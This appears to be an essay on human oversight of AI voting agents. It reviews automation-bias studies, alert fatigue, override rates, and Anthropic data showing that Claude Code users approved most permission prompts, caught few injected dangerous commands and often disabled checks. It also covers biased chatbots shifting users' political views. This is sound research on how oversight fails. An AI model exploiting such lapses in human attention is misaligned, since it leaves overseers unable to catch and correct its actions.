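Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated the bias in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), an experiment in which students operated a simple flight simulator. Some watched the gauges unaided, while others had a computer aid that told them when a gauge needed a response and was usually right. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. This is an error of omission, in which the person misses what the machine missed. Students also made errors of commission, in which they followed the aid when it was wrong. When it gave instructions that the gauges contradicted, they followed them about 65% of the time, although they knew from their training that the gauges were reliable.

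An agent's owner could make either error. If her app highlights the votes the agent is unsure about, she will probably look less closely at the others and miss a wrong vote that the agent was confident about. Or she might read in the proposal that the DAO's last advertising campaign attracted nobody and still accept the agent's yes vote.

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research and found the bias in experts as well as beginners. They concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it, and attributed it mainly to limited attention. People with several things to do look less at whatever a machine seems to be handling, and warning them does not increase the attention they have available.

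In a later experiment, published in 2000, Skitka and her colleagues taught people about automation bias, which reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Someone who knows about the bias can double-check an instruction on the screen, but nothing prompts them to check when the machine shows no instruction. A line in Ana's app warning that the agent makes mistakes might make her more sceptical of the votes she already reads, but it wouldn't draw her attention to the others.

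### Experiments with AI assistants

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested how far people follow a chatbot on puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could ask the chatbot for help. The researchers had secretly set it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

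In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without an assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on about half of the puzzles and adopted 79.8% of the wrong answers it gave them. Having the assistant also raised people's confidence in their answers by about 12 percentage points, though it was wrong about half the time.

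Automation bias accounts for only part of that 79.8%, because many people would have failed the puzzle alone. If those who consulted the assistant were as good at the puzzles as everybody else, about 46 in 100 would have found the right answer alone. No more than 20 in 100 found it after seeing the wrong one, so at most 44% of the people who could have solved the puzzle still did. That figure covers two steps in the formula for the correction rate, spotting the mismatch and keeping one's own view. The invented rates for Ana (50% and 70%) combine to 35%, which no longer looks especially pessimistic.

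*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) gave 2,784 people a task closer to checking an agent's work. Participants saw tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and marked the figure right or wrong. They caught 82% of the figures with mistyped digits, 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, and 31% of those they could recognise as wrong only by applying the definitions printed on the screen. The experiment had no group working without AI suggestions, so it can't separate misses caused by deference from those caused by the difficulty of the task. A wrong vote on a committee's rules would often resemble the errors that required the definitions, since the owner has to understand the rule to see that the vote is wrong.

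Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked one wrong. They missed more errors than the others but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy didn't suffer. Event Horizon's users faced a similar extra task, because they had to type an instruction to their agent to change a vote. Attitudes to AI mattered more than the design of the task. Sceptics caught more errors than participants who liked AI and automation, but also rejected more correct figures. People who choose to have a voting agent presumably like AI more than average, so they may be worse than average at checking one.

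Rewards have had mixed results. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%, and it made no meaningful difference. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. This group rejected 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones rather than more suspicious in general.

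The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Feedback may account for much of the result, given that the bonus alone failed in the other study, although that bonus was small and most people had little chance of winning it. If so, the result is discouraging for voting agents, because an app can't tell Ana straight after a vote whether that vote was wrong when nobody knows what she would have chosen.

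Time pressure seems to matter less than one might expect. With 30 seconds per puzzle, people who consulted Shaw and Nave's assistant adopted its wrong answers about as often as people with unlimited time (72.3% versus 74.6%). The literature review in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice to pathologists, also reports conflicting evidence on whether time limits strengthen the bias. But people solved fewer puzzles alone under the time limit, so they less often had a right answer of their own to defend.

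Explanations can make people defer too readily. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that people were more likely to accept an AI's recommendation when it came with an explanation, whether or not the recommendation was correct. If Ana's agent gives three good reasons for voting yes, she has more to read and is probably less inclined to object. A notice giving reasons on both sides might avoid this but would take longer to read.

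*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), by Jillian Fisher and colleagues, comes closer to voting than studies of puzzles or emissions tables, because political questions mostly don't have correct answers. Participants gave their opinions on unfamiliar political topics and divided a city budget between public services, with help from a chatbot that the researchers had made liberal, conservative or neutral. They moved towards the chatbot's side even when it conflicted with their own party's. Unlike that chatbot, a voting agent presents its answer as a prediction of its owner's own view, which could be harder to reject on a topic she has never considered.

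### Officials who can overrule software

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. About a third of people landed in the lowest profile, which in practice offered almost nothing, and they had no right of appeal. Counsellors could change a profile, but they did so in 0.58% of cases, or about 1 in 170, according to labour ministry figures cited in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Almost half of the counsellors had changed a profile at least once.

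Trust in the software doesn't seem to be why counsellors deferred to it. In a 2016 survey of 327 job centres, 44.6% said profiling did not let them give better assistance, according to Gov.pl's *Faster help from the employment office* (2019). But counsellors had to type a justification to change a profile, and the program displayed a reminder that it recorded every change. *Poland*, by AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making, adds that staff lacked time and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned the decision. In 2015, 69% of the profiling interviews took four minutes or less.

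The 0.58% also understates how often counsellors got the result they wanted. They entered people's answers into the program themselves and had to fit complicated circumstances into fixed options. In one office, staff made sure that homeless people ended up in the lowest profile whatever their score. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, describe such workarounds as an alternative to openly correcting the software. An agent's owner could similarly edit the agent's information about her until its prediction changes, and the operator might not count that as an override.

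Prisons in Catalonia use a program called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that an inmate will reoffend, which helps staff decide on parole and temporary leave. About 100 employees validate its results and can depart from them. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* quotes a Catalan official who says that the validators' conclusions match the program's "in 95% of cases, if not more". This is an estimate from someone who runs the system, and agreement doesn't prove that staff defer to the program. Carlos Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied RisCanvi, finds it about as accurate as human experts, so they would often agree anyway. He also finds it more lenient than prison officials, which suggests that some of them would have decided differently without it.

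Spanish police use VioGén to score the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner will face more. Officers can raise the score by hand, but a 2014 study found that they kept the automatic score in 95% of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit, gives the same figure. Officials also gave it in a New York Times investigation that appears in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). All three sources may be relying on the 2014 study.

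The same investigation shows the harm that can follow when police accept a score that is too low. About 14% of the women VioGén rated low risk later reported further harm, as did 8% of those it rated negligible risk. A judicial review covered 98 women who were killed after VioGén had assessed them, and 55 of them had a low or negligible score.

These figures can't be used to work out how many errors officials caught, because they don't include how often the software was wrong in the cases officials reviewed or what officials would have decided without it. Outcomes help only a little. In RisCanvi's 2014 data, more than four in five of the inmates it flagged did not reoffend, but that doesn't prove the ratings wrong, since a medium risk rating is a warning and not a forecast that someone will commit a crime. Secrecy makes accuracy even harder to establish, as Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski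 and Zieleńska point out about the Polish system in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?*.

### When people overrule the machine

Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova had better data for *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). They studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software scored each report of possible abuse or neglect to help staff decide whether to investigate. A fault had made the software display some wrong scores, and the researchers could calculate the correct ones. Staff were less likely to follow the software when the displayed score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. Their decisions had changed when the county introduced the software, so they weren't simply ignoring it.

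The hotline staff had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could notice when a score didn't match that information. Ana has similar evidence only on questions where she already holds a firm view.

Expertise and motivation seem to explain much of the disagreement between studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, while many of the nine paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. An agent's owner falls somewhere between the experts and the online workers. The vote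 is hers, but her chance of changing the result is usually tiny, and she isn't an expert on most of the proposals.

People can also trust machines too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, either their own or another person's. Those who had watched the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. An owner who sees her agent make one embarrassing error might therefore start checking everything it does, or revoke its authority, even if it still predicts her votes well.

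Algorithm aversion depends on a person noticing the agent's error. Beck and colleagues showed some participants three wrong AI figures at the start and others three right ones, and the two groups performed about equally well afterwards. Many people in the first group may never have realised the figures were wrong. Algorithm aversion is therefore a weak safeguard when an agent's mistakes go unnoticed.

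*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a later paper by Dietvorst and his co-authors, found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly. This is a problem for anyone who relies on the right to override as a safeguard, because having that right may lead people to accept a voting agent they would otherwise have refused, whether or not they ever override its votes.

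### Whether overrides improve decisions

Overriding an algorithm more often doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American judges who receive an algorithm's recommendation when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. They estimated how well each judge's overrides predicted misconduct by released defendants. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better. These judges seem to have made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and reacted less to striking recent events.

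A low override rate would be good news if the same held for voters, but a default vote is judged against the owner's own choice, whereas the researchers could check bail decisions against what defendants went on to do. The agent may know far more than Ana about advertising, but it can only predict her choice. Once she has looked and decided, her override is right by definition, even if the advertising would have been a bargain.

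Ana might reply that she wants whatever is best for the DAO and would rather trust the agent on that, as she would trust a doctor. This is reasonable, but she can't tell from "your agent voted yes" which kind of judgement she is accepting. The agent may have voted yes because it thinks the advertising will work or because it thinks she likes advertising. If the notice separated the two, she could defer to the agent on the first and check the second. She could accept its estimate that the campaign would bring in 200 members and still prefer to spend the money on something else.

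People can also override by mistake. Ana might misread a proposal on which yes means cancelling the campaign, or change a vote on impulse that she would have left alone after reading the proposal. Let e be the share of default votes that are wrong, r the correction rate and f the share of right votes that people mistakenly change. Overrides reduce the number of wrong votes only if

e × r > (1 − e) × f

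If 10% of the agent's votes are wrong and people correct them at the 8.4% rate from the first example, overriding does more harm than good once people mistakenly change more than about 9 of every 1,000 correct votes. If only 1% of the agent's votes are wrong, the limit falls to less than one in 1,000. Even rare mistakes could therefore cancel out the benefit of overriding a very accurate agent, so a screen asking people to confirm a change might be worth the small extra effort.

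### Oversight as an excuse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that the evidence suggests people mostly can't do this job. He also argues that because a person is supposed to catch the errors, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial software and to blame the overseer when it fails.

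The Catalan prisons illustrate the second objection. AlgorithmWatch reports that an inmate would find it very hard to appeal against RisCanvi's result, because judges treat the decision as the prison administration's. A voting agent's provider could similarly hold the owner responsible for a wrong vote, because she had a week to change it. Green's argument is weaker where people choose their agents, since an owner who knows the risks may prefer some wrong votes to not voting. The argument applies fully to Lavi's proposal to assign every citizen an agent.

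Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. For voting agents, evidence that oversight works could come from a trial measuring how many wrong votes owners correct.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article explicitly names. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk.

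*El Estado algorítmico*, a Spanish legal study, uses VioGén and RisCanvi to argue that the Act's oversight requirement is ineffective in practice. Both tools were in use long before the Act, so they show how officials use an ordinary right to overrule software, not how they would use a system designed to meet Article 14. Such a system would have to help officials stay aware of automation bias, but awareness is a modest remedy, given that Skitka's training reduced only one of the two types of error.

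The Act might not cover Ana's agent. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI intended to influence how people vote in elections and referendums, which could include an agent for public ballots but probably not one for a DAO. Even for public ballots, organisations that use such systems must assign trained and competent people to oversee them, but individuals who use them privately don't have to. The provider would still have to make overriding possible and help owners stay aware of automation bias. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, but the word "effectively" gives a regulator some grounds to ask whether they catch any.

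## What repeated notifications do to attention

Ana's voting agent would send her notices for years, and she may pay less attention to each one as they multiply. This decline, known as notification fatigue, makes her less likely to see the notice of a wrong vote. It probably also makes her less likely to spot the mistake if she opens the notice, since she may barely read it.

### Overload and habituation

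Notification fatigue has two possible causes. One is overload, in which people get more notices than they have the time or energy to consider. The other is habituation, in which people pay less attention to a notice because they have seen so many like it, even if they have time to read it. Sending fewer notices should help with overload, while changing how they look should help with habituation.

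In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested whether clinicians ignore alerts because of overload or habituation, using the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York. The software there reminded clinicians about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and warned them about dangerous drug combinations and allergies. If overload was the cause, clinicians who got more reminders per visit, or more repeats, should have acted on a smaller share of them. If it was habituation, the response to a new reminder should have started high and then fallen month by month.

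The results pointed to overload. Clinicians were 30% less likely to act on a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients they saw made no difference. Only one of six new reminders showed an early peak followed by a decline. That reminder was for flu vaccinations, which many patients had probably received elsewhere by late in the season.

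Suppose a doctor acts on 30% of reminders when each visit brings one, and the rate falls by 30% with each extra reminder:

| Reminders per visit | Share acted on | Number acted on per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.30 |
| 2 | 21% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 15% | 0.44 |
| 4 | 10% | 0.41 |

Adding a fourth reminder reduces the total number the doctor acts on, if the extra reminders are the cause of the drop. An observational study can't establish that, because patients with complicated illnesses trigger more reminders and also leave the doctor less time to act on them.

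Six reminders are also too few to rule out habituation. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. They also cite Baseman and colleagues' randomised trial of public health messages sent by email, fax or text, which are more like a voting agent's notices. Each additional message per week cut the odds of remembering a message's content by 41%, which would lower a 50% chance to about 37%.

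### Drug alerts in hospitals

In research on drug alerts, a doctor who sees a warning and orders the drug anyway has "overridden" the alert. The equivalent for Ana is ignoring a notice and leaving the default vote in place, so a high override rate in a hospital corresponds to a low override rate for a voting agent. "Dismiss" is a clearer word for what the doctors do.

Clinicians dismiss drug safety alerts most of the time. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians dismissed between 49% and 96% of alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) put the average dismissal rate for drug interaction warnings at 79.8%.

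Many of these dismissals were sensible. In one study in the 2006 review, experts agreed with 95.6% of doctors' decisions to dismiss a valid alert. Doctors often have information about the patient that the software lacks. But O'Sullivan and colleagues found that estimates of inappropriate dismissals ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, so the average dismissal rate is a poor guide to how many warnings doctors were wrong to ignore.

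A low correction rate doesn't prove fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined how to measure alert fatigue. They recommend looking for a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. For a voting agent, that would mean comparing an owner's correction rate in the first months with the rate a year or two later. A rate that was low from the first week wouldn't be a sign of fatigue.

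Repeated notifications are a particular problem. After dismissing a reminder once, clinicians in New York dismissed 87.9% of its repeats for the same patient that year, compared with 51.9% when they had acted on the first one. A DAO that votes on the same grant every quarter would produce similar repeats. If Ana ignored the first notice because she agreed with her agent, she can reasonably ignore the fourth, unless the grant has doubled since.

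### Permission prompts for coding agents

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, provides closer evidence because its users check what an AI is about to do for them. In its original default mode, it asked for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and a later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports 97%. Unlike a default vote, these actions required the user's approval, so users had to act to let a mistake through.

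A 97% approval rate could be reasonable if nearly all the commands were safe. To find out what people missed, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

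The drop looks like fatigue, though part of it could have another cause. Testers who approved everything without reading would have answered more prompts, so they may have been overrepresented among those who reached 50. The testers were also working in a test environment, where a mistake would have mattered less than in their own code. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the comparison, because it was replacing the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

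An automated check would be harder to build for votes. Deleting a company's database is a bad idea for almost any user, so software can learn to block it without knowing much about the user. A vote for advertising, however, is wrong only if Ana would have voted against it. A second AI model could catch some of the agent's misreadings, but it would have to predict her choice from much the same information.

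People also turn prompts off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. If an agent asks Ana about every committee appointment, she might mute it and then miss the vote she cared about.

Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for a whole piece of work, a much higher rate than for single commands. Plans probably need changing more often than commands do, so attention probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But the result does show that people who approve nearly every command will still object to a larger proposal. A voting agent's equivalent of a plan might be a statement of how it intends to vote on this year's spending proposals, which Ana could correct once instead of checking 30 separate votes.

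### Inattention or a different kind of supervision

Experienced users manually approve actions less often but may still be paying attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

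Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Beginners approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, requiring approval for every action would add work without necessarily making anyone safer.

This is plausible, but interruptions are an imperfect sign of vigilance. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of cases), and another 17% of interruptions came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more help. The figures also don't measure how many mistakes users missed, and someone who interrupts 9% of turns can still approve a dangerous command in between.

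The strategy also works better for software than it would for votes. As Anthropic acknowledges, programmers can test code and compare versions before releasing it. If an agent breaks a program, the program usually stops working, which gives the user a reason to look. A wrong vote causes no such failure. Ana could watch her agent for a year and see only a list of votes, most on questions she has never considered.

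She could still watch for patterns. If the list showed that her agent had supported 38 of 40 spending proposals, she might suspect that it had misunderstood her, even without reading the proposals. Most of the polls would have closed by then, so correcting the agent would mainly improve later votes.

### Fewer, clearer or batched notices

Cutting the notices that nobody needs, the obvious remedy, can raise the response rate without improving people's attention. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' dismissals fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant drug alerts. The share of alerts they acted on doubled, from 7% to 14%, but the removal of alerts could account for the whole change. If the hospital had removed 50 of every 100 alerts, all of which the pharmacists were already dismissing, the same 7 responses would be 14% of the remaining 50. A provider that dropped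 its least useful notices could report a similar improvement even if people corrected no more votes than before.

Giving the more serious alerts more force has a clearer effect. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital system with three levels of alert. The system stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions it flagged at the mandatory level, 54.2% at the warning level and 0.99% at the reminder level. The levels covered different kinds of problem, so some of the difference reflects how serious the problems were. Even so, reminders stopped almost no prescriptions, and a notice that Ana can swipe away works like a reminder.

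Labelling an alert as serious is a weaker measure, and it can backfire. When a Dutch hospital added seriousness levels to its drug alerts, doctors were better informed but dismissed more of them, according to van der Sijs (2009), in *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. Perhaps the labels helped doctors skip minor warnings faster. That would be useful for votes too, provided the software knew which ones were minor to Ana. Most of the evidence for such remedies is limited. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, notes that tiered alerts, required justifications and software that learns which alerts to suppress have shown feasibility only in single-site studies.

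Providers could also group notices together. In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 237 smartphone owners in India to two weeks of receiving their phone notifications as usual, in hourly batches, in three batches a day or not at all. Those who received three batches a day felt more attentive, less stressed and more in control of their phones than those who received notifications as usual. People who received none got few of these benefits and were more anxious about missing something.

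These are participants' own reports of how they felt, and the researchers didn't test whether anyone made better decisions. *Batching Notifications Can Improve Attention, Well-Being, and Productivity*, a post about the trial, adds that the trial included no objective measures of learning or memory. The researchers also batched notifications from all of the participants' apps. Batching only a voting app's notices would barely reduce interruptions on a phone that receives 60 a day.

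### What a voter could read in a year

Suppose Ana's agent casts 200 votes a year, and checking each one against a short summary takes three minutes. Checking them all would take ten hours a year, which would cost her €120 at the value she put on her time earlier, €4 for 20 minutes. Reading every proposal properly, at 20 minutes each, would take almost 67 hours.

If 10% of the votes are wrong, the agent casts 20 wrong votes a year. The provider could send her notices in several ways:

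| Design | Messages a year | Her time | Wrong votes put in front of her |
|---|---|---|---|
| A notice for every vote | 200 | 10 hours | 20 |
| A weekly digest, three minutes per vote | 52 | 10 hours | Up to 20 |
| A weekly digest, three minutes in total | 52 | 2.6 hours | Up to 20 |
| Ten selected questions | 10 | 30 minutes | 1 if chosen at random, 10 at best |

A notice for every vote tells her about each one while she can still override it. But this works only if she keeps reading about four notices a week, year after year, even though most report votes she agrees with. Few of the people described so far have spent anything like the ten hours a year this would take, though that isn't an unreasonable amount of time for a citizen to spend on politics.

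The digest cuts the number of interruptions by three quarters, but the reading takes just as long. If Ana gives each digest only three minutes, she has about 47 seconds per vote, enough to recognise a question she feels strongly about but probably not to understand a new one. A digest can also arrive too late. If she had three days to object to each vote and proposals opened evenly through the week, the objection period for four in seven would end before the next digest reached her. A DAO could avoid this by keeping every poll open for well over a week, but decisions would take longer.

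Reviewing ten selected questions would take far less of her time, even at 20 minutes each (3 hours 20 minutes in total), but she would never look at the other 190 votes. Even a perfect selection would leave 10 of the 20 wrong votes standing, and a random one would leave 19 on average.

That may still be no worse than notifying her of everything. If 200 notices wore down Ana's attention until she caught only 5% of the wrong votes, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands late in a session, she would correct one wrong vote a year. Ten questions would match that if two of them concerned wrong votes and she corrected one of them. For two of the ten to concern wrong votes, the software would have to find wrong votes only twice as often as random selection would.

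## Confirmation thresholds: which votes the agent should ask about

If Ana will look at only 10 or 20 questions a year, her agent needs a way to choose them. A confirmation threshold is a rule for which votes an agent must ask its owner about before casting them. Buterin proposed that the agent should ask when it is unsure how its owner would vote and the issue is important. Such a rule can catch several times as many wrong votes as choosing questions at random. But it relies on the agent's estimate of its own accuracy, so the agent will not ask about a vote when it is confident but wrong.

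### The asking rule

Let p be the probability that the agent's choice is right, V the cost to Ana of a wrong vote, r the chance that she gives a considered reply in time, and c the cost of asking her, including the interruption. If the agent votes without asking, Ana's expected loss is (1 − p)V. If it asks, she avoids that loss whenever she replies. The agent should therefore ask if

r(1 − p)V > c

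Suppose r is 50% and c is €1. If a wrong vote would cost Ana €20, the agent should ask when p is below 90%. If it would cost her €5, the agent should ask only when p is below 60%. On a yes-or-no question, an agent that picks the likelier answer should be right at least half the time, so it should never ask when a wrong vote would cost her less than €4.

This is close to the earlier inequality for when checking a vote is worth Ana's effort, with 1 − p as the chance of an error. The agent can estimate that chance for each vote, whereas Ana had to apply one average error rate to all of them. If she will answer only a fixed number of questions, the agent can ask about the votes with the highest r(1 − p)V. Habermolt's weekly email ranks actions only by the risk of misrepresentation, so a likely mistake about something trivial would rank above a less likely one about something important.

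The idea goes back to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 analysed pattern-recognition machines that could reject a doubtful case instead of classifying it. Computer scientists now call this selective prediction, and Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to deep neural networks in 2017. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites both as background. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) uses a test in which a model gains 1 point for a right answer, loses λ points for a wrong one and gets 0 for abstaining. The model should answer only if its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 75% when λ is 3. The asking rule gives the same threshold when V = 1 + λ, c = 1 and r = 1. A voting agent needs the term r because Ana may not answer.

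### A worked example

Suppose Ana's agent casts 200 votes a year and is more confident about some than others. Reading a proposal properly still takes time she values at €4.

| Chance the agent is right | Votes | Expected wrong votes | Cost to Ana of catching one wrong vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 140 | 4.2 | €133 |
| 80% | 40 | 8 | €20 |
| 60% | 20 | 8 | €10 |

The agent can expect to cast about 20 wrong votes. If it asks about the 20 votes it is least sure of, Ana catches 8 wrong votes if she answers every question and 4 if she answers half. Twenty votes chosen at random would include only 2 wrong ones, so this rule finds wrong votes at four times the rate of chance. In the earlier example, ten selected questions would match a notice for every vote at twice the rate of chance.

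Importance can change the order. The agent should ask about an 80% vote before a 60% vote if the 80% vote matters more than twice as much to Ana, but a 97% vote would have to matter more than 13 times as much as the 60% vote.

One question can also cover several votes. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir et al., 2025) proposes AI agents for people who own shares through funds, and suggests asking these investors in advance about themes likely to come up, such as climate policy. If one question about advertising settled five votes that the agent had an 80% chance each of getting right, Ana's answer would prevent one expected wrong vote, compared with 0.4 for a question about a single vote at 60%.

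The agent in the example is right 90% of the time overall, which may be optimistic. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that models given more than 500 of a person's survey answers predicted other answers with 71.7% accuracy. That was about 88% of the rate at which people gave the same answers when researchers asked them again, so people repeated their own answers only about 82% of the time. Some of the votes counted as wrong would therefore reflect changes in Ana's opinions rather than the agent's mistakes.

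### Whether the agent knows when it is unsure

An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy. For example, when it is 80% confident in its votes, about 80% of them should be right. Suppose Ana's agent is 97% confident in its 140 surest votes but gets only 90% of them right. It then casts 14 wrong votes instead of about 4, and doesn't ask her about any of them.

For an agent to use its confidence to decide which votes to ask about, that confidence must be calibrated and also higher when the agent is right than when it is wrong. An agent that claimed 90% confidence on every vote and was right 90% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help it choose which votes to ask about.

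In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing*, Chan, Di and colleagues (2025) tested a rule for when software should ask a person instead of answering for them, using 88 people who answer surveys for pay. They gave GPT-4o, a language model, each person's answers to 25 demographic questions and three surveys on topics such as crime and health care. The model then predicted the person's answers to 43 more questions on a seven-point scale. If the model gave its prediction a probability above 75%, the software filled in the answer, and otherwise it asked the person.

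The software answered 51.1% of the questions itself, with an average error of 0.97 points. On the questions it passed to people, its predictions were off by 1.47 points. The model's confidence only roughly separated better predictions from worse ones. A one-point error may do little harm in a survey, but in a vote it can change a yes to a no when the prediction is near the middle of the scale.

Other results are also mixed. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024) found that even when the model was highly certain, its predictions of people's preferences were only about 80% accurate. Fulay and colleagues cite a more encouraging 2023 study of Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements. Language models given a person's earlier votes predicted their other votes accurately and were well calibrated. Past votes may be a better basis for an agent's confidence than a large file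 of personal facts. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), models with a person's full survey record scored 0.748 for accuracy, against 0.746 for models with only demographic facts and 0.629 for random answers. On Habermolt, Low and colleagues found that agents with longer profiles of their users didn't write more distinctive opinions. An agent shouldn't become more confident about Ana's views just because it has more notes on her.

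The method of getting a prediction from a model matters too. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on ten models, using 32 million simulated answers to political surveys from the United States and Germany. Methods that relied on the probability of the model's first word often predicted individuals' answers poorly, and their predictions tended to change when the researchers reordered or relabelled the options. If a provider used such a method, Ana's agent might give yes a high probability only because yes came first on the ballot.

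*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model's stated confidence is just more generated text, because the model has learned how people express confidence rather than how often they are right. It cites evidence that models are systematically overconfident. A provider can correct for this by comparing the agent's predictions with answers the agent hasn't seen. If the agent was right on 90% of the votes where it claimed 97%, the provider can treat 97% as 90%. This makes the threshold more accurate but doesn't change how the agent ranks those votes by confidence.

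A single confidence correction for all owners could also be wrong for some of them. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) tested how well three models predicted people's answers on a vaccine item. All three were less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats, and one model's average error was 2.7 times as large for Republicans. Unless the models were also less confident about Republicans, a correction based on everyone's answers would leave an agent overconfident about Republicans' votes and underconfident about Democrats'.

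### Whether the agent asks when it should

Even an agent with useful confidence estimates may not act on them. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested whether models do by strengthening or weakening their internal confidence signals, and concluded that these signals help determine when a model abstains. But abstaining can still be a poor guide to errors. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models answered factual questions and then saw them again with the option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 85% of the questions it had got wrong, but also on 65% of those it had got right. For Gemma 4 31B, the figures were 17% and 14%. An agent that abstained like GPT-4o would ask Ana about far too many votes, and one that abstained like Gemma would choose which votes to ask about little better than at random.

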